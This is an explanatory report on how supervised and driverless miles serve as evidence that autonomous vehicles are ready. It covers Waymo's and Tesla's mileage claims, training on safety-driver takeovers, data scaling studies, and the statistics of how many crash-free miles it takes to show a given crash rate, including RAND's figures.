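# Safety-driver miles and driverless miles as evidence that autonomous vehicles are ready

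## Miles with a safety driver and miles without one

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic by itself. Some companies already run them as taxis. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was carrying passengers in 14 cities with nobody at the wheel by September 2026, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, also have robotaxis on the road.

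A developer normally starts with a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and removes that person later, so its fleet builds up two kinds of mileage. Supervised miles are those the automated system drives while someone in the vehicle has the job of stepping in if necessary. That person may be a trained safety driver, a company employee with fewer controls, or the car's owner. Driverless miles are those the system drives when nobody in the vehicle has that job. Passengers may be aboard, so Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles.

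Whether a mile counts as supervised or driverless depends on what the company expects of the people in the car, whatever they end up doing. A mile is still supervised if the safety driver never touches the controls, and still driverless if an engineer rides in the back seat as a passenger. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, sort California's mileage reports in much the same way, and they add that human assistants still monitor the driverless cars remotely.

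### The system and the people who watch it

The automated driving system ("the system") is the hardware and software that does the driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition from SAE International, an engineering association whose vocabulary most of the industry uses. The system must be able to perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. In Waymo's vehicles, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed an onboard computer. The brakes and steering have backup actuators because no human is there to compensate if one fails.

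A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the system and can take over at once. Waymo has also called this person a "trained vehicle operator" or "specialist". Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that these operators monitor the driving and prepare to act if a conflict develops, but do not normally navigate, plan a path or work the controls. A takeover, which regulators call a disengagement, is any moment when a human ends or overrides automated driving.

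A safety monitor can have fewer controls than a safety driver. Tesla used monitors when it opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Electrek reported that for the first two months, Tesla employees sat beside the empty driver's seat with a finger ready to press a button that stopped the car. A person with only that button cannot steer around a cyclist or accelerate out of the path of a truck. After Tesla extended the service to highways on September 1, it moved the monitors to the driver's seat. Gizmodo still called them safety monitors, although they now had a safety driver's controls, so the job title alone is a poor guide to how much help the system had.

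### What the automation levels separate

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the vehicle gives continuous help with both speed and steering, but the human remains the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes this as "you drive, you monitor" in *Levels of Automation*. SAE International's chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Tesla says the owners of the cars it sells to the public remain responsible for the vehicle at all times, so every automated mile in those cars is a supervised mile.

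At Level 4 the system is fully responsible for the driving, and the vehicle needs no human driver, but only within a limited service area and set of conditions. This is the operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer designed the system. Waymo's driverless domain in 2020 was part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day and by night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. (Level 3 lies between: the system drives, but a human must be available to take over on request. Level 5 would be a Level 4 system with no limits on where or when it can drive.)

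A system's automation level does not show whether a safety driver was present for its miles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the levels by the role that the design gives the human, regardless of how well the human performs it. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, an owner who looks at a phone in a Level 2 car is still accumulating supervised miles, though poorly supervised ones. A Level 4 system also remains Level 4 when its developer tests it with a safety driver. Waymo described its system as Level 4 in 2020, when human operators had been in the vehicle for nearly all of its automated miles.

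### From manual driving to public passengers

Waymo introduces its vehicles to a new city in a regular order, which Webb, Smith and colleagues described in 2020. People first drive the vehicles manually. The vehicles then drive themselves with a trained operator aboard, and they operate without one only after Waymo has judged them ready for that place and those conditions. Denver is a convenient example because local reporters followed each step.

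Roughly a dozen Waymo cars arrived in Denver on September 2, 2025, with human drivers at the wheel, and their first job was to map the streets, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025). A human does all the driving in this phase, so its miles provide data but are neither supervised nor driverless. In London, Waymo's staff drove tens of thousands of miles by hand, and the company used that mileage as a baseline and to train its system in a simulated version of the city (Waymo, 2026).

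Next, the system drives while the human stays in the driver's seat. The Colorado Sun (2025) described this person as a "backstop", who would take up that role in Denver once the cars had passed certain safety benchmarks. The length of the manual driving phase varies. In London, manual driving began in December 2025, and supervised driving had started by mid-April (Leggett, 2026). According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company uses the supervised phase to compare the system's performance with an established baseline and to look for local peculiarities that require software changes.

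In July 2026 Waymo announced driverless rides in Denver for its employees, which The Colorado Sun (2026) described as the precursor to a public service. The first members of the public rode in September, about a year after the first mapping drives, and Waymo planned to admit more gradually. California's permits follow a similar progression, with separate stages for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial operation.

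When the vehicle changes, testing starts again with a person on board. In July 2026, Waymo was beginning to test the Hyundai IONIQ 5, a new model for its fleet, with a specialist present (Waymo, 2026), although it had already counted 271.3 million driverless miles in other vehicles. Waymo evidently does not consider those miles enough on their own to run a different car with nobody at the wheel.

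Some companies carry passengers before they remove the safety driver, so a count of passenger trips is no substitute for a count of driverless miles. Uber's London robotaxis, which use technology from the British developer Wayve, appeared in September 2026 with people still at the wheel (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). Waymo's Phoenix services were providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week by early 2020, but only 5 to 10 percent of those rides were driverless.

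### Why a total of "autonomous miles" is ambiguous

In January 2020 Waymo announced that its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. The company told reporters that the first 10 million had taken a decade and the second 10 million just over a year. Autoblog (2020) reported these figures without separating miles driven with a human at the wheel from miles driven without one. The same article mentioned that Waymo had begun to offer a limited number of rides without backup drivers, so a reader could easily have concluded that a large share of the 20 million miles was driverless.

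In October 2020, Waymo reported that it had driven over 20 million "self-driving" miles through September, of which 74,000, or less than 0.4 percent, were driverless. Webb, Smith and colleagues explained that Waymo counted a mile as "self-driving" whenever the system controlled the vehicle, with or without a safety driver. The imbalance was smaller but still large in Phoenix, where the driverless service operated. Schwall and colleagues counted 6.1 million miles with a safety driver there in 2019 alone, against 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020.

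Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown more than three-thousandfold, and the company now publishes it separately, but its terms are no clearer. Waymo's April 2026 announcement about London refers to "autonomous driving with trained specialists behind the wheel" and, a few lines later, to 170 million "fully autonomous" miles in the United States. The first phrase describes supervised driving and the second describes driverless driving, so the reader has to notice the word "fully". News reports can blur even this distinction. In *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026), WSOC-TV reported that Waymo's "driverless cars" were "operating autonomously" in the city, and then that a specialist was still behind the wheel.

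None of these statements is false under its own definitions, but a total of "autonomous miles" could be almost entirely supervised, as Waymo's was in 2020, or entirely driverless. To interpret the total, readers need to know who was in the vehicle and what the company expected that person to do.

A crash-free mile with a safety driver shows that the system and the human together avoided a crash, while a crash-free driverless mile shows what the system did without that human. The supervised mileage total doesn't distinguish miles the system handled by itself from miles on which the human braked just in time. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged the difference when they presented Waymo's record, noting that an operator can change the vehicle's path to avoid a possible collision, so the outcome may differ from the one the same vehicle would have had alone. Yet a developer must decide whether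 to remove the safety driver before it has many driverless miles, and at first it may have none. The question for the rest of this report is how much supervised miles can show about a vehicle driving alone, and how far driverless miles, once available, can settle whether it is ready.

### Crash rates and the human benchmark

A measure of safety has to account for how far a fleet has driven, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its driving improves. The usual measure is crashes per million miles. This rate means little unless it is clear which crashes it includes, because counting every contact gives a far higher rate than counting only crashes that cause serious injuries.

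The 2020 Phoenix figures show how combining supervised and driverless miles can mislead. Schwall and colleagues recorded 18 actual contacts across both kinds of driving, or about 3 per million miles. They counted contacts of every severity, down to a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The driverless miles included one collision in 65,000 miles, which would be about 15 per million. A single collision cannot establish a rate, so this does not show that the cars were five times worse without their operators. But almost all the miles in the combined figure were supervised, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell how little was yet known about driverless driving.

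A crash rate also needs a point of comparison, normally the crash rate of human drivers, known as the human benchmark. A fair benchmark has to come from similar roads. Waymo estimates that, on the kinds of streets it uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The benchmark must also allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates include about a third of injury crashes. Even with a well-made benchmark, judging a supervised fleet against it compares one person driving with a machine and a trained human working together.

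## How supervised miles are used for training

Supervised miles are one of the main sources of data developers use to make a system good enough to drive without a safety driver. The car records its drives, and engineers turn parts of the recordings into examples and train the next version of the software on them.

### From a recorded drive to a new version

The car records its sensor data, what its software planned and what it then did. A fleet produces far more data than developers can usefully transmit and label, so they select which data to use. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, fits its customers' cars with a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events", according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied supervised cars in three Chinese cities, where every takeover triggers a recording of the 30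 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Waymo runs a program called the Critic over its logs to find poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and adds feedback from riders, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

People or software then label what each clip contains. Waymo's automatic labelling programs sort clips into categories. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA used software to determine from map data whether the car was turning, changing lanes or keeping to its lane. They accepted a small share of wrong labels and inspected the odd cases by hand. A recording of a human driver already contains some of the labels needed for planning, because the path the driver took from any given moment is the path the model should produce.

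*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Waymo model is trained. The model receives five seconds of history: the positions, speeds and headings of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Training adjusts the model until it assigns a high probability to the movements that actually followed. A short further round of training, with the intended route as an extra input, turns it into a planner for the car.

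The developer then tests the new version on stored scenes. In simple replay, the other traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the new version does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, a recorded car may run into it from behind. Waymo therefore considers replay insufficient and runs simulations in which the other road users react. The simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced in February can start from a real event and continue it with artificial camera and lidar data. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after these tests and a separate safety review.

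Waymo no longer trains mainly on supervised miles. The company once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more data from driverless miles, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Since a driverless recording contains no human correction, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each event that the Critic flags and trains the system on that. A developer without a driverless fleet has to use manual and supervised miles, and a system learns different things from each.

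### Why copying human drivers is not enough

In imitation learning, engineers train a model to do what a human did in the same situation. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane at a sensible speed, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a bad position. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere the humans seldom were. The model has fewer training examples for that position, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch between training situations and driving situations "covariate shift".

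*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how badly errors can compound when a model imitates a human driver. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in the kinds of situation the human met. If errors did not affect later steps, the model would make about Tε errors in a drive of T steps. In the worst case, however, it never recovers from its first error and errs at every remaining step. A first error at any of the T steps can then lead to up to T errors, so the expected total can reach T²ε.

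For example, a system that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. At an error rate of one in 100,000, it would make 0.006 errors a minute if errors didn't compound and up to 3.6 if they did. The higher figure is an upper limit, and a car that recovers easily from small errors will stay far below it. But compounding explains why a model can match human recordings closely and still drive badly.

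*DART* (2017) recounts that Dean Pomerleau and his colleagues saw their early self-driving car, which learned by imitating human drivers, steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. More recordings of good driving do little to help, because good drivers seldom get into such positions. At Waymo, Bansal and Krizhevsky found in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that plain imitation could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples. They altered the human recordings to create cases in which the car collided or left the road, and penalised the model for these outcomes. The model then coped with complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car.

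*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that ten times as much data did not solve the problem either. The researchers repeatedly overrode the model driving a simulated car with a 30-degree steering command for 0.3 seconds, then returned control to it. On one route, a model trained by plain imitation hit the guardrail after the second disturbance, while the researchers' model, trained with the help of a learned simulation, finished the route.

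Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A model trained on human examples drives, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. The model then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the expert could recover quickly from the model's errors, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game, where a crash harms no one. On a public road, the same procedure means letting an imperfect system approach danger, which *DART* lists among the drawbacks of such methods.

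### Takeovers as corrections

A developer can do something close to DAgger on a real road with a safety driver aboard. The system drives, so it gets into the situations that its own errors produce, and the human steps in when one of them looks dangerous. The recording contains the system's plan, when the human rejected it and what the human did instead. Neither manual nor driverless miles contain both the system's mistakes and a human driver's response to them.

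Takeovers are imperfect corrections. Drivers sometimes take over when the system's plan was reasonable, and a model that copies them learns to avoid a good manoeuvre. When the danger is real, they often act later than would be best. The recording also includes the system's bad driving in the seconds before the takeover, so a model that imitates all of it learns to respond late. Ren and colleagues gathered 11,162 usable takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, 35.8 percent of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a car failing to follow a right turn on its route. Another 33.5 percent concerned lane changes, and 22.3 percent concerned obstacle avoidance.

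Ren and colleagues therefore changed the examples. They shifted the human's manoeuvre earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, added variations on the system's own plans, and trained a second model to score these candidates. A candidate replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. This happened for about a third of the recorded paths in that window.

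The researchers compared the resulting versions on 587 difficult scenes, reconstructed from takeovers kept out of the training data. The system already on the road passed the automatic checks, including those for collisions, in 70.9 percent of the scenes. A version trained to copy the recordings passed in 75.3 percent, and the version with corrected examples passed in 81.6 percent. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original system braked too gently and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and almost stopped.

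The recorded traffic in these scenes did not react to the car, and hard scenes cannot give a failure rate for ordinary driving. But both retrained versions used the same recordings, so comparing them gives evidence about the value of takeovers. More than half of the total improvement came from correcting the human's response, and the rest came from copying it.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on the moments before a takeover. In their simulator, a program with full knowledge of the traffic took over if, for example, it predicted a collision within one second. For the second before each takeover, they trained the model to produce a verbal warning suited to the danger ahead. This training, together with practice in the reconstructed scenes, raised the driving score by 4.93 points over an earlier model, to 89.72, and lengthened the average time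 to collision by 11.76 percent. The program never hesitated or misjudged the traffic, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from well-timed takeovers, but real takeovers are often poorly timed.

### What more data buys

The largest published study described here, by Baniodeh and colleagues, used 5.6 million miles of driving. Waymo's safety drivers drove all of those miles by hand, so the study doesn't directly measure what supervised miles add. The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), at seven levels of computing effort. At each level, larger models were trained on fewer examples, and the team looked for the best combination of model size and number of examples.

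Prediction error, L, fell along a curve of the form L = aCᵇ + L∞, where C is the amount of computation, b is a negative number and L∞ is a floor that the error approaches. The researchers estimated that the best way to use ten times as much computation would be to train a model about four times as large on almost three times as many examples. More data therefore accounted for only part of the improvement. The researchers could not tell whether the floor reflects the unpredictability of road users or the limits of their dataset, which they note consists mostly of uninteresting driving such as going straight.

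The researchers also found that the models that predicted better drove better in simulation. Each scene lasted 30 seconds. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far along its route than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation grew. Because this count combines crashes with differences in pace, it does not show how much safer the larger models were. The study included no road test.

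Naumann and colleagues got less encouraging results from a simpler model that turns camera images directly into a path. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and measured the distance between its predicted position three seconds ahead and the human driver's actual position. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. They estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000. A larger model matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours, so the smaller model itself, as well as the amount of data, limited accuracy.

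When the models drove in a simulator, extra data stopped helping much earlier. On two highway scenarios with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at about one kilometre once the models had 256 hours of training data, even though prediction error kept falling. A larger model did not help. The paper attributes the plateau partly to the compounding errors described above.

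Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found a similar split in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which used 30,000 hours of driving. Their fitted curve implies that each doubling of the data cut prediction error by about 12 percent. In simulated driving, safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples, out of an eventual 4 million.

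Simulated driving kept improving in one of these studies and stalled in the others. No single explanation accounts for the difference, because the studies used different models, scenes and definitions of failure, and Waymo had more than 50 times as many hours as Naumann and colleagues. None of the studies supports a simple conversion of miles into safety.

The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. Zheng and colleagues kept their dataset the same size but doubled the share of two rare kinds of scene that their model handled badly. Errors in those scenes fell by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and by 22.8 to 32.9 percent when they quadrupled the share. These changes required only hundreds or thousands of additional examples of those scenes.

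Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of training clips in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divided driving clips into groups, for instance by city, and used small trials to estimate how quickly adding clips from each group would stop helping. They then always took the next clip from the group expected to help most. With 42 percent fewer clips, their model matched the score of one trained on the full dataset. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that training data should expose the model to interactions that affect safety rather than aim at "accumulating more frames."

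### The 10-billion-mile argument

Tesla has far more supervised miles than any company discussed so far because its customers drive them, using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that they must watch. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would need "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a very long tail of complexity. The post, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), contains no calculation to support the figure. Musk had earlier put the requirement at 6 billion miles, as Electrek pointed out, and Tesla's customers had driven nearly that many by the end of September 2025.

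A reasonable argument supports the number. The "long tail" consists of many different situations that are each rare, and a developer can train on real examples of them only if its cars come across them, which takes many ordinary miles. Suppose a certain hazard occurs once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a year would meet it about once a decade. Tesla's customers, who drive about 29 million miles a day with FSD on, would meet it nearly three times a day, and about a thousand times in 10 billion miles. Zheng and colleagues got useful improvements from adding about that many examples.

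The usual objection is that most of these miles are uneventful. "Not all data is equal", Electrek wrote in an article doubting that reaching any mileage milestone would make cars autonomous. Research partly supports this objection. Lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the data that Naumann and colleagues used, and they saw little benefit from adding more of the same mixture. Companies with large fleets can filter out the uneventful miles, but then total mileage no longer measures the amount of training data. Tesla's published total counts miles driven with FSD engaged, but a mile adds nothing to training if the car doesn't upload a recording of it or engineers discard the recording.

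Tesla's total of supervised miles passed 10 billion in May 2026, including 3.7 billion in cities, and Carscoops noted that an unsupervised version still did not seem close. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that by October Tesla was aiming for the second quarter of 2027, and only within its Robotaxi service zones. This does not refute Musk, who wrote that the miles were needed, not that they would be enough, but it does mean that nobody can use the figure as a test of readiness.

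Waymo goes further and argues that improving a driver-assistance system is the wrong route to driverless operation. It says that driving without a human exposes the system to new situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". This is plausible, since a takeover ends the episode before anyone learns what the system would have done next. But Waymo offers no experiment comparing the training value of supervised and driverless miles, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo because of its head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still make a faster route possible.

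### What training miles can and cannot test

Even if Musk is right about how much data training requires, the size of a training set does not measure how reliably the finished system drives. Developers select training examples because they are difficult, whereas a failure rate has to include the quiet miles as well. The 11,162 takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected cannot show how often the cars needed help, because the dataset leaves out the driving in between. (Takeover rates have further problems as a measure of safety, since they depend on the human's caution too.)

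Training adjusted the system until its output matched the answers in these examples, so good results on the same recordings would be weak evidence of how it performs on new roads. Naumann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their training and test areas geographically separate.

A developer cannot simply count recorded miles as evidence for a newly trained version, because older software or human drivers drove those miles and training is meant to change how the system drives. The new version may be worse in some situations even if it is better on average. When Ren and colleagues trained their system to copy the takeover recordings, its overall success rate rose, but in scenes where another vehicle cut in front it fell from 86.9 to 84.9 percent.

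Supervised miles are better evidence about things that do not depend on whether a human is ready to step in, such as mapping errors. If a map shows a lane that roadworks have removed, the car's sensors will detect the mismatch whoever is in the driver's seat. Waymo relies on detailed maps to start validation in a new area, so it has good reason to find such errors before it removes the specialist.

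The same applies to many hardware faults. A camera that fails in the heat or a loose connector will fail just as readily with a safety driver aboard, so supervised hours help to estimate how often such faults occur. These faults vary by vehicle model, which is one reason for Waymo to start again with a specialist aboard in the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Supervised miles don't show whether the car could stop safely after a fault if nobody took the wheel.

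Comfort is even easier to test, because every trip includes braking and turning, so a modest number of miles gives plenty of examples. Waymo's Critic can rate how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes on both supervised and driverless trips. The supervised data will make the car seem slightly more comfortable than it is if safety drivers tend to take over just before the hardest stops.

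## How many miles it takes to show a given crash rate

Crash rates take longer to measure than comfort because crashes are rare. A fleet may drive many miles without a crash because it is safe or because it is lucky, and statistics can show how many miles it must drive before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The calculation works only for driverless miles, since a safety driver prevents some of the crashes that would otherwise be counted.

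### The chance of a crash-free record

If a fleet crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and a crash on one mile doesn't change the chance of a crash on any other, its crashes follow a Poisson process. If we divide n miles into m short, equal stretches, the chance of a crash in any one stretch is about rn/m, so the chance of completing them all without a crash is about (1 − rn/m)ᵐ. As m grows, this approaches exp(−rn), where exp is the exponential function.

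The product rn is the average number of crashes the fleet would have over that distance. The chance of having no crashes is 37 percent if that average is one, and 5 percent if it is three.

A fleet that averages r crashes per mile has probability exp(−rn) of driving n miles without a crash. To show with 95 percent confidence that its crash rate is below r, a fleet must therefore drive enough miles without a crash that this probability is at most 5 percent. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the fleet needs about 3/r crash-free miles.

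American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Injury crashes are far more common, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. If the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough. That benchmark lies between Waymo's estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco.

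The same formula shows how little a short test proves. California's permit rules include a distance of 50,000 miles. Over that distance, a fleet with exactly the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would average 0.19 injury crashes and would have none about 83 percent of the time. A fleet with twice that rate would have none 69 percent of the time. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, or 16 times the benchmark.

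Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95 percent confidence" in a crash rate means a fleet with a worse rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the tested fleet has a 95 percent chance of being better than that rate, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

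### When the record contains crashes

A fleet that has had a crash can still show that its crash rate is below a benchmark, but it needs more miles. The chance of having at most one crash in n miles is exp(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is 4.74. For the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs about 1.26 million miles if it has had one injury crash and about 1.67 million if it has had two.

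Once a record includes crashes, analysts can also estimate the crash rate with a confidence interval, which contains the rates that fit the record reasonably well. For Waymo's early driverless record in Phoenix, which includes one collision, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 86 collisions per million miles. The combined rate of about 3 per million, from mostly supervised driving, is well inside that range.

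The precision of a crash-rate estimate depends on the number of crashes recorded. With x crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 crashes, and to within 10 percent about 384. A safer fleet has to drive more miles to record that many crashes.

### The RAND study

The best-known mileage figures come from *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for three kinds of claim, using US figures for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes as benchmarks.

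| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, after a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, if it is close to the benchmark, is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
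| The fleet is safer than human drivers, if it is in fact 20 percent safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures for a 20 percent improvement allow for two kinds of mistake. A fleet no safer than human drivers should seldom pass, and a fleet that really is 20 percent safer should pass at least 80 percent of the time. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance needed is

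n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 95 percent confidence and the 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of passing. Without the second requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough for deaths, but half of all fleets that were 20 percent safer would fail the test. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements are extremely hard to confirm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that confirming a 5 percent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

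They considered even these figures optimistic, because they had treated the human rate as known and fixed. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the US death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The figure of 275 million miles also depends on the choice of 95 percent confidence. It would fall to 64 million at 50 percent, which the car industry sometimes accepts for individual components, and rise to 422 million at 99 percent.

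In 2016 Google had 55 test cars and about 1.3 million automated miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving, at least for deaths and injuries, before releasing the cars to the public.

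Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. At its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million, the smallest of the figures for deaths, in early July. That mileage establishes the claim in the table only if nobody died in a crash involving the fleet. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

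It also does not refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which was about evidence gathered before release. Waymo was already giving driverless rides in Phoenix when its driverless total was 74,000 miles, so it covered nearly all of this distance after it began carrying passengers.

At 4 million miles a week, it would take 42 years to drive 8.8 billion miles and more than 50 to drive 11 billion, the larger figures for deaths. But Waymo's total exceeds every figure for injuries in the table. Mileage on this scale is enough to estimate the injury rate fairly well, but it gives little information about the death rate.

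### Roads, clusters and missing reports

All these figures hold only if the test miles resemble the miles the claim is about. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles by day and five by night. If 90 percent of its test miles are by day, its recorded rate will be about 1.4. A service using the same cars but driving half its miles at night would have a rate of 3. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised a similar point about Waymo, whose record comes from pre-mapped urban roads. RAND's benchmark, by contrast, covers every kind of American road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

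The formula also assumes that crashes are independent. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a flooded junction or confusing roadworks that cause one car to crash may cause others to crash on the same day. This clustering makes a crash-free record weaker evidence of a low crash rate. If crashes always came in pairs, the chance of avoiding them for n miles would be exp(−rn/2), and the distance needed would double to 6/r. Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths have a mild form of this problem, because they are counts of people killed and one crash can kill several. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a cautious version of the calculation for failures that may depend on one another.

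Missing reports also increase the miles needed. If a company learns of only three-quarters of its injury crashes, it needs 4/r miles with no known crash instead of 3/r. Underreporting is a smaller problem for driverless cars, which record their own drives, than for the human drivers in the benchmark.

Even a complete count of failures can omit details needed to assess safety. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a program that checks the car's plans and intervenes when one looks dangerous. The program can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. They found that even a cautious assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

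### Whether old miles count after an update

The assumption that r stays constant is the most troublesome, because developers keep changing the software. A record of 275 million miles may cover many software versions, and its crash rate is an average over all of them. The public will ride in cars running the latest version, which may have driven very few miles.

Under a strict reading of the mathematics, n returns to zero with every software update. A large fleet can still drive enough miles between updates to test the rates of common events. At 4 million miles a week, it would cover the 0.8 million miles needed for the injury-crash benchmark in less than two days. But it would need more than a year to cover the 275 million miles needed for the fatality benchmark, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

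It is also hard to detect that an update has made a fleet less safe. A fleet that has one injury crash per million miles and drives 4 million miles a week would average four such crashes a week, but by chance it would have eight or more in about one week in 20. If the company treats eight as its alarm level and an update doubles the crash rate, there is still a 45 percent chance that the first week will bring fewer than eight crashes. A few more weeks of data would reveal the increase in injury crashes, but a doubling of the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

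Another approach is to forecast from the trend in failures, since software usually improves as engineers fix its faults. Zhao and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper with "reliability growth" models, which predict the next failure from the gaps between past ones. They fitted several models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover reports from California. The predictions differed at first, but after the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most put the typical distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The researchers considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for showing that serious failures are very rare. An update can break the trend and even raise the failure rate sharply, and the forecast will not reflect the change until the next failure.

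A better argument for counting some of the miles driven before an update relies on a backup system. Many designs include a simpler one that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. If the backup catches most dangerous errors and the update doesn't change it, the overall crash rate might change little even when the main driving software changes a lot. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a possible justification for assuming a constant rate, but only as a first approximation, because new driving software makes new kinds of error and the backup may not catch them equally well.

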